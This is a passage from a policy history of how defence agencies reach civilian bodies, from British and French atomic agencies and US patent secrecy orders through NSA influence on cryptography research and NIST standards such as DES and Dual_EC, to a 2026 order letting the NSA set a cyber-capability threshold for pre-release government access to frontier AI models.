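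Lord Wynne-Jones, a scientist, objected that the customer was becoming its own contractor. He had worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment during the war, and remembered how hard it was for outsiders to get useful information from a military laboratory. The new law partly met this concern. The Authority kept most of its patents and had a right of access to information that passed to the ministry. It could also pay the ministry to continue the civil work at Aldermaston, making the Authority the customer. But it could no longer experiment with nuclear explosives on its own initiative, and needed the Defence Secretary's agreement to work even on peaceful ones.

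David Owen, a former defence minister, thought Parliament's ignorance mattered more than the transfer. He said that the armed forces interpreted need-to-know so strictly that very few ministers knew anything about nuclear decisions, and that Parliament had nothing like the US Congress's powerful committee on atomic energy. Another MP, Tam Dalyell, had asked to see only the unclassified work at Aldermaston, and the ministry had refused.

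### The French Commissariat

General de Gaulle's provisional government founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA) in October 1945. It was a civilian agency under the head of the government, but its founding ordinance listed science, industry and national defence as purposes of its research. Its first scientific head, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Communist who opposed atomic weapons. The government dismissed him in 1950.

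France acquired the means to make a bomb before it decided to make one. In 1952 the National Assembly approved a plan for reactors at Marcoule, in the south, that would produce large amounts of plutonium. Communist deputies proposed an amendment to forbid military use of the plutonium, but the Assembly rejected it. Deputies could support the plan as an investment in energy without taking a position on the bomb.

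In December 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France met ministers and officials to discuss atomic weapons. Participants later disagreed about whether he had approved a weapons programme or only preparatory studies. The CEA nevertheless created a secret weapons unit under an army officer, Albert Buchalet, and gave it a deliberately dull name, the Bureau d'études générales (office of general studies). Many of the agency's scientists did not want to be involved. In the spring of 1955 the next Prime Minister, Edgar Faure, publicly ruled out work on atomic weapons, but the studies continued.

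Two agreements turned the studies into a programme. In May 1955 the ministers for the armed forces, finance and atomic energy agreed that defence money would go to the CEA. Under a second agreement in November 1956, just after the Suez crisis, the CEA would supply the plutonium and build the experimental device, and the armed forces would prepare for the test. In April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard signed an order to be ready for a test in early 1960. De Gaulle returned to power that June and kept to the schedule, and the first French bomb exploded in the Sahara in February 1960.

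By then the secret unit had become the CEA's military applications division (DAM), which still designs, makes, maintains and dismantles French warheads. The armed forces ministry pays for this work from the defence budget. A joint committee of the armed forces and the CEA acts as a kind of liaison body, but it also manages the programme, which the two sides call their *œuvre commune*, or common work.

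### Money, parliaments and the power to refuse

In both countries the defence budget came to pay a civilian agency for warheads. This gave the defence ministry a say over how many it got and when, but less power than an ordinary customer has, because it could not buy them elsewhere. In Britain, Carrington solved this by having the ministry take over the supplier. French governments have left the DAM inside the CEA, perhaps because the CEA's weapons, submarine reactors and civil research had developed together and would be hard to separate.

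British ministers hid the cost and details of the work from Parliament, but MPs knew in 1954 that they were creating an agency to make weapons. French deputies voted for plutonium production without being told that it would be used in a bomb, and a Prime Minister later denied to them that the weapons work was happening while it was under way. They did not properly debate the nuclear force until late 1960, after the first French test. Even then, the government avoided a direct vote on its bill by making it a question of confidence and surviving motions of censure.

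The British Authority could have declined an arrangement proposed by the Minister of Supply, since nothing in the 1954 Act obliged it to accept. The Minister would then have had to persuade the Lord President to order it to comply. Requiring the agreement of two ministers was a real safeguard, but it was little help to the operators at Windscale when the whole government wanted tritium. Individual French scientists could refuse to work on the bomb, and some did, but this did not stop the agency from recruiting others.

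The French case also shows that a civilian agency can be more eager than its government to pursue weapons work. Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the CEA from 1951, was among the bomb's most determined supporters, and he built up the weapons work while prime ministers were still hesitating. In June 1958 de Gaulle made him minister for the armed forces, putting him in charge of the CEA's customer for that work.

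## Patent secrecy orders and the review of cryptography papers

Atomic and space agencies belong to the government, so a defence department can reach them through ministers, budgets and committees. It doesn't have these channels to private inventors or university mathematicians. In the United States, defence agencies have mainly used the patent system to reach these people, because anyone who wants a patent must first describe the invention to a government office. In the 1970s, when academics began to publish serious work on cryptography (the science of codes and ciphers), the NSA also took an interest in their grants and later asked to see their papers before publication.

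### How a secrecy order works

Congress first allowed the Patent Office to keep inventions secret in 1917, but only in wartime. The U.S. Congress' *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* made the power permanent. For an invention in which the government has no property interest, the procedure is as follows:

1. Patent Office staff check the application against lists of sensitive technologies supplied by the defence agencies.
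2. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that disclosure might harm national security, he shows the application to those agencies. They include the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and NASA.
3. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and must withhold the patent.
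4. The order lasts for up to a year. The agency can renew it every year, without limit, if it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy.
5. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
6. The inventor can also claim compensation from the agency that wanted the order, both for the damage it causes and for any government use of the invention, and can sue if the agency offers too little.

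An inventor who deliberately breaks the order risks two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent.

The 1951 Act therefore covers private research that the general classification rules do not, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. The screeners do not review an idea that the inventor publishes straight away or keeps as a trade secret.

The Commissioner is a civilian but has almost no say over secrecy orders. The House Committee on Government Operations wrote in 1980 that his office "waits table for invention secrecy". His staff can point out that an invention is already in print, which persuaded agencies to withdraw 15 orders in 1979. Otherwise the office does as the agency asks. In fiscal year 1979 it received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 orders. In 200 of those cases the application arrived with classification markings,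 so most orders covered work by the government or its contractors.

The inventor's safeguards were weaker in practice than in the statute. US Patent and Trademark Office regulations let an inventor appeal to the Secretary of Commerce only after petitioning unsuccessfully to have the order lifted. Congress had considered a similar requirement in 1951 but removed it from the bill. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

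Inventors rarely received compensation. They had filed 29 claims with the Department of Defense since 1945, and it had settled three without litigation. Defence agencies argued that an inventor who could sell only to the government lost nothing if the government decided not to buy. But the secrecy order itself could stop an inventor from looking for other customers.

Patent secrecy orders went without their yearly review for 27 years. Congress had let orders continue without renewal during a national emergency, and the one Truman declared in December 1950 suspended the renewal requirement until March 1979. In one case, the Michigan company Conductron made secret radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft, and by 1970 it had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap that only a blast furnace could destroy. The molten metal would have stuck to the furnace walls and made the furnace classified too,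 so the Air Force declassified the tiles that September. But the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

### How many orders there are

The Patent Office's latest official figures, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, run to fiscal year 2024, which ended that September.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
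|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

More secrecy orders were in force in 2024 than at the end of 1958, when there were 6,149. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and the NSA requested only two. The number of new orders on private inventors varies so much from year to year that the zero in 2024 means little. A video called *Your patent sucks* gives unofficial figures for fiscal 2025 of 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors.

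These are small numbers for an office that receives about 600,000 applications a year (IPWatchdog, *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 2025). But outsiders cannot judge whether the agencies choose well. The government had not released its current criteria for imposing an order when the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reviewed the system.

### Davida and Nicolai

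In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. George Davida, an associate professor at the university, had invented it with support from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian agency for funding basic research. Six months later he received a secrecy order. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), a history for a National Academy of Sciences panel, reports that the Patent Office did not give reasons, say how long the order would last or mention any right of appeal.

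The same month, a group led by Carl Nicolai in Seattle received a secrecy order on the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio. Most radios send a voice on a regular wave. Reason's *Data Privacy* explains that the phasorphone used an irregular wave generated from a code, so only a receiver with the same synchronised code could follow it. It would cost about $100, far less than its competitors. Time reported that the inventors had declined the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consultancies.

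Both cases drew protests and much press coverage. The Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October, for different reasons.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it without noticing that the material was already in the open literature. He then required a committee of senior staff to review such requests. But he rejected the complaint about academic freedom, telling the journal *Science* that an inventor who seeks a patent intends to share the idea only for profit. Inman said the question would never have come up if Davida had simply published. The House committee was unimpressed by the excuse about middle managers, since the Act makes the head of the agency responsible.

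Inman had approved the Nicolai order himself. He said that the senior reviewers disagreed about the scrambler and that in such cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". The dates do not quite fit this account, because he also said that he set up the senior review after the publicity about Davida, and the two orders were issued in the same month. The reviewers may instead have been deciding whether to keep the Nicolai order. An Army summary of the case records only that the order ended "during a major media attack on the secrecy system", which suggests that the publicity mattered more than any new technical finding.

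Nicolai's group claimed $2.5 million in compensation. The Army refused, arguing that the Patent Office had never withheld a patent because it had lifted the secrecy order before it was ready to grant one. The claim was still pending at the NSA in 1980.

By then the NSA had reduced its secrecy orders to seven, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. The government had never relied on patents for its best cryptography. In 1937 an Army board decided that two machines by the codebreaker William Friedman were too important to describe even in a secret patent application.

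### The NSA and the science foundation

Secrecy orders could not stop a professor from publishing a theorem, but many of the professors had NSF grants, which gave the NSA another possible way to influence them.

In June 1975 a researcher who worked with both the NSA and the NSF told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. Weingarten held up new grants while the NSF's lawyers looked for such a law. Six days later they reported that they could not find one and that the NSA's lawyers did not know of one either.

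In April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" of the field. He told them what his lawyers had said. One of the visitors said that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send them grant proposals for comment, but he would not accept secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

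Corry then wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants. John Pasta, the head of Weingarten's division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it. He replied to Corry that the NSA could comment on scientific quality like any other reviewer, and that applicants could ask for unsigned copies of its comments. This was a sensible defence, because the foundation needed the opinion of the NSA, which had most of the government's expertise in cryptography, and applicants needed to read any objections in order to answer them.

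The arrangement broke down in August 1980. An NSF official telephoned Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, and said that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official said it was an "interagency matter". Inman called him the next day to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman declined. He had not applied to the NSA, and he feared that if it tried to classify his results and he refused, he would lose his funding without due process.

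Inman told *Science* that the NSA simply wanted to start its own grants programme, which the foundation's director had suggested to him in 1978. But according to Wallerstein, Inman wrote in his letters to the foundation that openly publishing the results of Adleman's proposal, and of another by his RSA co-inventor Ronald Rivest, would probably seriously harm national security.

In December the foundation funded Adleman after all, on the new condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version before Rivest received his grant in September 1981. The NSA made the first award from its own unclassified programme in fiscal year 1982.

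### The voluntary review of papers

The NSA worried that open research might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers it could not break, show them that their existing ciphers were weak, or help them read American messages. Cipher machines also stay in service for a long time, so a new theorem could expose a weakness in a machine designed decades earlier. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War.

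These fears were reasonable, but banks and other businesses were beginning to send valuable data over telephone lines and needed good ciphers too. Too much secrecy would have left them open to fraud and sabotage. The NSA could not show outsiders the evidence for its side, so a fair comparison was nearly impossible.

The NSA lacked the legal power to stop publication. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private member of an engineering society, warned that presenting papers at an upcoming symposium might break arms export laws. The society held the symposium anyway, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support the speakers. Nobody was prosecuted, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

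In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the President's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private researchers to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. They thought a narrower review before publication might survive in court if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed about the existing rules but wanted clearer powers. In a speech in January 1979 he suggested that any new restriction should cover only a central core of critical information, that the government should have to justify it before a judge, and that people who lost money should receive prompt compensation.

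Inman also asked academics to discuss the problem. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, with money from the NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they could not tell how much secrecy was needed. They had not sought security clearances, so they accepted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis.

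In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and announces which subjects it wants to see.
2. Authors send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submit them to a journal.
3. The NSA promptly returns each manuscript with any changes, cuts or delays it would like, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a second opinion from a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members, and the President's science adviser appoints three.
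5. The author and the journal decide what to publish, and may ignore the advice.

The appeal committee was a better safeguard than anything in the Invention Secrecy Act, because the NSA appointed only a minority of its members. Authors could also publish while a dispute was still unresolved.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that basic research in cryptography could not be separated from its applications. As he had told Congress in 1980, cheap microprocessors let engineers turn an almost abstract idea into a working machine overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. The second fear was fair, because the group had accepted the need for secrecy without seeing the evidence.

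By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found security problems in two and resolved both with the authors. That was a respectable start in a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, but the NSA still worried that the growing number of researchers made it more likely that a "blockbuster" paper would be published before the agency's reviewers could act.

The scheme faded as the field grew. It had suited a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another, but it gave unwilling authors no reason to take part. It also could not stop a paper from spreading once copies were circulating. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. But a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

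### National Security Decision Directive 189

In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which set a general rule for fundamental research. The directive defines this as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must classify it. Otherwise the government may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, except as statutes provide.

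The directive makes it harder for an agency to use informal pressure or a vague grant condition to block publication of unclassified work. An official who wants secrecy has to classify the work, which means meeting a formal standard and taking responsibility for the decision. But the directive's broad exception for statutes leaves the Invention Secrecy Act, the export control laws and the rules on Restricted Data in force.

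Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the directive was still in effect, and in a 2010 memorandum the Department of Defense told its research managers to follow it. No President appears to have revoked it since, although one could do so without Congress's approval. The directive gives little protection to most research at frontier AI companies, which pay for the work themselves and keep many of the results as trade secrets.

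## The NSA and civilian encryption standards

In the 1970s, the NSA helped the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian laboratory in the Commerce Department, to publish a cipher, while also worrying about what professors might publish on cryptography. Congress renamed the bureau the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. The NSA has advised it on encryption for about half a century. NIST now also houses CAISI, the government's civilian centre for testing AI models.

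The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones. A strong public cipher helps with the first job but makes the second harder. NIST's staff have had to guess which job a piece of NSA advice was meant to serve, often without seeing the reasons for it.

### The Data Encryption Standard

By the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards wanted a standard cipher for the government's unclassified data. It invited proposals in May 1973, got few responses and tried again in August 1974, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). IBM then submitted a cipher that originated in a banking customer's request to protect messages to and from cash machines. The Bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. *Data Encryption Standard*, a short official history by NIST, says the Bureau's two leading staff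 members on the project worked with "their former NSA colleagues". The cipher became a federal standard in 1977, and banks around the world adopted it.

The rules of the cipher were public, so its security depended on a secret key, a string of ones and zeros shared by the sender and the receiver. IBM wanted a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they compromised on 56, according to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history. An attacker with no better method has to try every possible key, and each bit removed halves the number of keys. Cutting the key from 64 bits to 56 therefore made the search 256 times easier, and cutting it to 48 would have made it 256 times easier again.

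Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a key short enough for its own computers to find. At a workshop in August 1976, National Bureau of Standards officials said that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. One scientist replied that by 1990 somebody could build a $72 million special machine that would do it in a day. The Bureau itself estimated that year that a one-day machine would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. The two estimates for a one-day machine were similar, and an intelligence agency could afford either.

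The critics were right that the key was too short. In July 1998 John Gilmore, the programmer who had earlier posted Ralph Merkle's paper on the internet, built a $250,000 machine that could find a DES key, as eWeek's *We Owe Much to DES* recounts. The search took less than three days, and the same machine would have needed 256 times as long for a 64-bit key.

They also distrusted the cipher's internal tables, known as S-boxes. The cipher scrambles a message 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. In each round, eight tables replace six-bit inputs with four-bit outputs. The tables are the only part of the cipher that simple algebra cannot undo. IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen them, because the NSA had asked it not to discuss some findings from testing. Many people thought the NSA had hidden a "trapdoor" in the tables, a weakness that only it could exploit.

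In 1978 the Senate committee's staff reported that the NSA had not tampered with the design. They found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables. But they published only a summary of their classified study, which gave sceptics little reason to change their minds.

The explanation came from Coppersmith (1994), an IBM mathematician who had helped to design the tables. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, he revealed that IBM had known by 1974 about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, which outside researchers worked out only in the late 1980s. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Before each table, the cipher combines both messages with the same bits of the key, so the key doesn't change the difference between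 them. If a table tends to turn one difference into another particular difference, the attacker can follow a likely pattern through the rounds and work back to the key.

IBM's designers chose tables that disrupt these patterns. For any input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the designers allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. A pattern therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of surviving each table where the messages differ, and roughly a (1/4)ⁿ chance of surviving n of them. The designers also made every pattern pass through many tables. As a result, the best differential attack known in 1994 needed the target machine to encrypt about 2⁴⁷ messages chosen by the attacker. Arranging that is usually far harder than trying 2⁵⁶ keys on one's own machine.

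IBM and the NSA kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own work, but the tables do resist the attack that outsiders later found. It is less clear how much credit the NSA deserves, since Coppersmith mostly credits IBM, while Johnson writes that the agency worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables.

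The critics had therefore been wrong about the tables for 17 years. The NSA probably made the cipher harder for ordinary criminals to break but easier for itself. With strong tables and a short key, the best practical attack was to try every key, which favored whoever had the most computing power.

### The 1984 directive and the Computer Security Act

Until 1984 the NSA could only advise the Bureau. That year President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 145, which gave the NSA control over government computer systems holding "sensitive but unclassified" information, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy campaign group EPIC. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, then issued a second directive that extended the NSA's authority to computers outside the government.

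The Commerce Department also had to send its computer standards to a group of agencies for review before issuing them. Many people saw this as a military intrusion into civilian business. Some members of Congress also disliked making policy by directive, since the Reagan administration had issued more than 200 such directives between 1981 and 1987 and made only five public.

The U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for standards to protect sensitive information in federal computers. The Bureau's authority did not cover classified systems or certain unclassified military and intelligence systems. It was to draw on the NSA's advice "where appropriate", and to use the NSA's technical guidelines only as far as it judged them suitable. The act also guaranteed the NSA a seat on a new advisory board, whose other members came mostly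 from outside the government.

Congress had the Secretary of Commerce issue the standards but let the President reject or change them. The President could not delegate this power, and he had to notify two congressional committees and publish his decision. To block a standard it disliked, the NSA would therefore have to persuade the President to oppose it publicly.

### The 1989 memorandum

In March 1989 Vice Admiral William Studeman, the NSA's director, and Raymond Kammer, the acting director of NIST, signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the Act. Kammer said that it "provides a structure for discussions" when civilian and classified concerns conflicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a study for Congress, reprints the text. The most important part works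 like this:

1. NIST and the NSA each choose three of the six members of a Technical Working Group.
2. Before NIST tells the public about a security technique that it plans to develop for sensitive data, the group checks that it is consistent with national security.
3. If the two agencies cannot resolve an issue within 60 days, either may take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce.
4. The issue may then go to the President through the National Security Council.
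5. Neither agency may act on the issue until it is settled.

The halt on action favored the NSA despite the equal membership. NIST's job was to publish standards, and the NSA sometimes wanted it not to, so in those cases a deadlock gave the NSA what it wanted. The 60-day limit applied only to the first stage, and the Secretaries and the President had no deadline. The Atomic Energy Commission had been in a stronger position under the 1946 Act, because it could carry on with its plans while the armed forces appealed.

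NIST also promised to ask for the NSA's help on "all matters related to cryptographic algorithms", although Congress had required it to seek help only where appropriate. Either agency could end the memorandum with six months' notice.

### The criticism and the reply

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected within weeks. Its witness, Socolar (1989), argued in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that NIST had given the NSA more than the consultative role Congress intended. The memorandum allowed the President to stop a standard before the Secretary of Commerce had issued anything, possibly without Congress ever hearing about it, whereas under the Act he would overrule a finished standard and tell Congress.

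NIST told the auditors that the procedure covered only proposed research in new areas and did not give the working group power to approve standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still badly delay a project that NIST thought worthwhile. He also disliked the clause that made NIST accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without doing its own evaluations. He acknowledged that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, who might exercise firm control despite it.

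In December 1989 NIST and the NSA replied in a joint letter to the House Committee on Government Operations. They said that the Act plainly put NIST in charge, and that the memorandum described only the areas where they would work together. According to the letter, the working group had equal numbers from each agency because each had to give the other technical advice. The letter also said that appeals could concern only national security and that the NSA had no veto. The agencies attached the letter to the memorandum so that their successors would read the two together, but they did not change the memorandum's wording.

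The best argument offered for making NIST stop work when the NSA objected was about timing. NIST involves the public early, often years before it issues a standard. If the NSA waited for a finished proposal, a dangerous technique would already be public, and the President could not undo that. This is a reason to show the NSA proposals early, but it does not explain why NIST should then have to stop work until the NSA agreed or somebody higher up decided.

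The agencies also promised that the Commerce Department would never act while an unresolved technical issue might harm national security. They meant to reassure Congress that the halt took nothing away from NIST, but they came close to conceding the critics' point, because the NSA had most of the expertise needed to judge whether harm was likely.

Five years later the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the memorandum appeared to cede to the NSA "much more authority than the act itself had granted or envisioned". Officials from both agencies told the Office that nobody had ever used the Act's appeal procedure, which they took as a sign that the relationship was working well. The procedure would also go unused if the NSA could settle disputes in private before there was a standard for the President to reject.

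### Signatures and the Clipper chip

The working group soon disagreed over digital signatures, which let the recipient of an electronic message check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. In 1982 the Bureau had asked for proposals on the underlying technique, public-key cryptography, but it dropped the project at the NSA's request. In 1989 NIST's members of the working group preferred the RSA cipher, which could both sign messages and keep them secret. The agencies instead chose an algorithm developed with NSA funding that could only sign messages.

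The General Accounting Office based this account on NIST memoranda. The NSA objected that the released papers gave an incomplete picture and that the managers of both agencies had agreed with each other. NIST also had its own legitimate reason to avoid RSA, because RSA was patented and NIST wanted a standard that people could use without paying royalties.

NIST published the proposal in 1991, and the public comments came from 90 opponents and 13 supporters. Some opponents thought 512 bits was too short for one of the numbers on which the algorithm's strength depended. NIST and the NSA raised the maximum to 1,024 bits, and the standard appeared in May 1994. Outsiders could get the standard strengthened because they could see how the algorithm worked.

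The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, an algorithm that the NSA had designed and kept secret. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two custodians, so that police with a warrant could listen in. Even the advisory board that Congress had created in 1987 knew nothing about the plan beforehand. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Congress that a defence agency seemed to have effective control of a Commerce Department standard.

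In June 1994 newspapers reported a flaw in the Clipper chip feature meant to give police access to encrypted communications. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a more open review would have let people deal with such problems before the standard came out. Use of the chip was voluntary, and few private customers wanted it.

The NSA also had power over companies that made encryption products because it carried out the technical reviews that determined which products they could export, using mostly classified criteria. The administration agreed to let companies export products whose keys the government could obtain, but denied that it was using export controls to force anyone to adopt the Clipper system.

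NIST was poorly equipped to resist the NSA. In 1994 it had about 38 people working on computer security and a direct appropriation of $4.4 million for the work. Other agencies, mainly the Department of Defense, had supplied 30 to 40 per cent of the programme's total funding since 1990.

NIST managed the replacement for the Data Encryption Standard much more openly. In 1997 it announced a public competition for a cipher with keys of at least 128 bits. Cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's entries at open conferences, and in 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians. The NSA also advised NIST, but NIST did not have to rely on that advice.

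### Dual_EC

NIST's work on random numbers went badly wrong at about the same time. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them with a generator, which turns a small amount of real randomness into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

In the early 2000s the NSA proposed a random number generator called Dual_EC to a committee that was writing standards for the banking industry. NIST's staff were working with the committee, and in June 2006 NIST included Dual_EC as one of four generators in its own standard. Dual_EC was an odd choice because it was far slower than the others, and researchers had already found that its output was slightly less random than it should have been.

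The more serious problem was two fixed numbers built into the generator. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret third number that linked them. Anyone who knew the secret could predict the rest of the generator's output from a short stretch of it, and nobody else could tell that the secret existed.

In 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where the constants came from. A contractor who had worked on the generator told him the NSA did not want the question discussed publicly. The NSA said it had produced the constants in a secure, classified way and wanted to keep using them. The committee compromised by adding a method for users to generate their own, but companies that wanted government certification for their products still had to use the NSA's constants.

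Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the weakness in a short conference talk in August 2007, but were careful not to accuse anyone of having planted it. The security writer Bruce Schneier publicised their finding that November and advised people not to use Dual_EC. NIST left it in the standard. Dual_EC was slow enough that most engineers would have avoided it anyway, but RSA Security had made it the default in a widely used programming toolkit.

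In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *ProPublica* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme costing about $250 million a year that aimed partly to influence commercial encryption standards. The *Times* wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found in Dual_EC in 2007. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default. RSA denied ever agreeing to weaken its products. NIST dropped Dual_EC from its draft guidance in April 2014 and from the final standard in 2015.

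The case against the NSA is very strong but still circumstantial, because nobody has published the secret number. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA director of research, wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual_EC once outsiders had shown that a trapdoor was possible. He called its failure to do so regrettable but did not admit that there had been a trapdoor.

The weakness could also help people other than the NSA. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code into its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own constant, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced that constant with another.

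### Advice that NIST could not check

NIST asked seven outside experts to review how it had come to standardize the Dual_EC random number generator, and its main advisory committee published their findings in July 2014. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that NIST had received two clear warnings about Dual_EC and had deferred to the NSA both times. Ronald Rivest, whose research had worried the NSA in 1980, thought it highly likely that the agency had designed the generator to leak users' keys.

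The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, record the sources of the advice it received, and be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It did not tell NIST to stop consulting the NSA. Doing so would have deprived NIST of the largest group of cryptographers in the country and violated a 2002 law that required consultation. The committee also advised NIST to ask for changes to any consultation requirement that interfered with its independence.

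Hiring would help, but NIST is unlikely ever to match the NSA's knowledge, and civilian officials cannot safely rely on the agency's record instead. In the 1970s the NSA supported tables for the Data Encryption Standard that it would not explain, and they turned out to be good. An official who trusted the agency on that record thirty years later would have accepted unexplained constants that were almost certainly bad.

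NIST can make up for some of this by refusing to standardise anything that outsiders cannot check. In 1977 that would have meant either rejecting good tables or revealing a valuable attack. The policy would have had little downside for Dual_EC, because NIST could have generated new constants by a public method. That would have removed the danger without anyone having to prove wrongdoing by the NSA.

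## NSA testing of frontier AI models before release

NIST issued encryption standards, and the NSA advised it. In June 2026, President Trump reversed those roles for frontier AI with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the NSA's Director decides how good at hacking a model must be before the government asks to examine it ahead of release, and NIST is one of several bodies that give advice.

### What the order sets up

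The White House gave three departments 60 days to design the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of Defense (acting through the NSA's Director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult several White House officials and the head of NIST. Under section 3 of the order, the scheme works like this:

1. The agencies maintain a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
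2. The NSA's Director sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

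Developers sometimes give a powerful model first to a few organisations, such as banks and utilities, so that they can repair their systems before everyone else gets it. The government's 30 days come before this partner stage, earlier than many accounts suggest. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually follows the partner stage, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days.

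Before setting the threshold, the NSA's Director must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy), the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The list includes nobody from the Commerce Department, which houses NIST, so NIST has input into the benchmark's design but no guaranteed input into the threshold.

The sentence that gives the Director this power refers only to the threshold and does not specify who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Liu, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), reads the order as giving the Director both decisions. That is the natural reading, since the order mentions nobody else who could make the second decision.

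The order also does not define "access", so a developer could host the model itself without handing over the weights. The agencies must protect the developer's intellectual property and limit how officials use the model, but the White House left the details to them.

The White House wrote that nothing in section 3 of the order authorises mandatory licensing, or any other compulsory approval, for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The NSA cannot use the order to stop a company from releasing a model that alarms it, but another agency might be able to stop the release under a different law.

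### What the order leaves out

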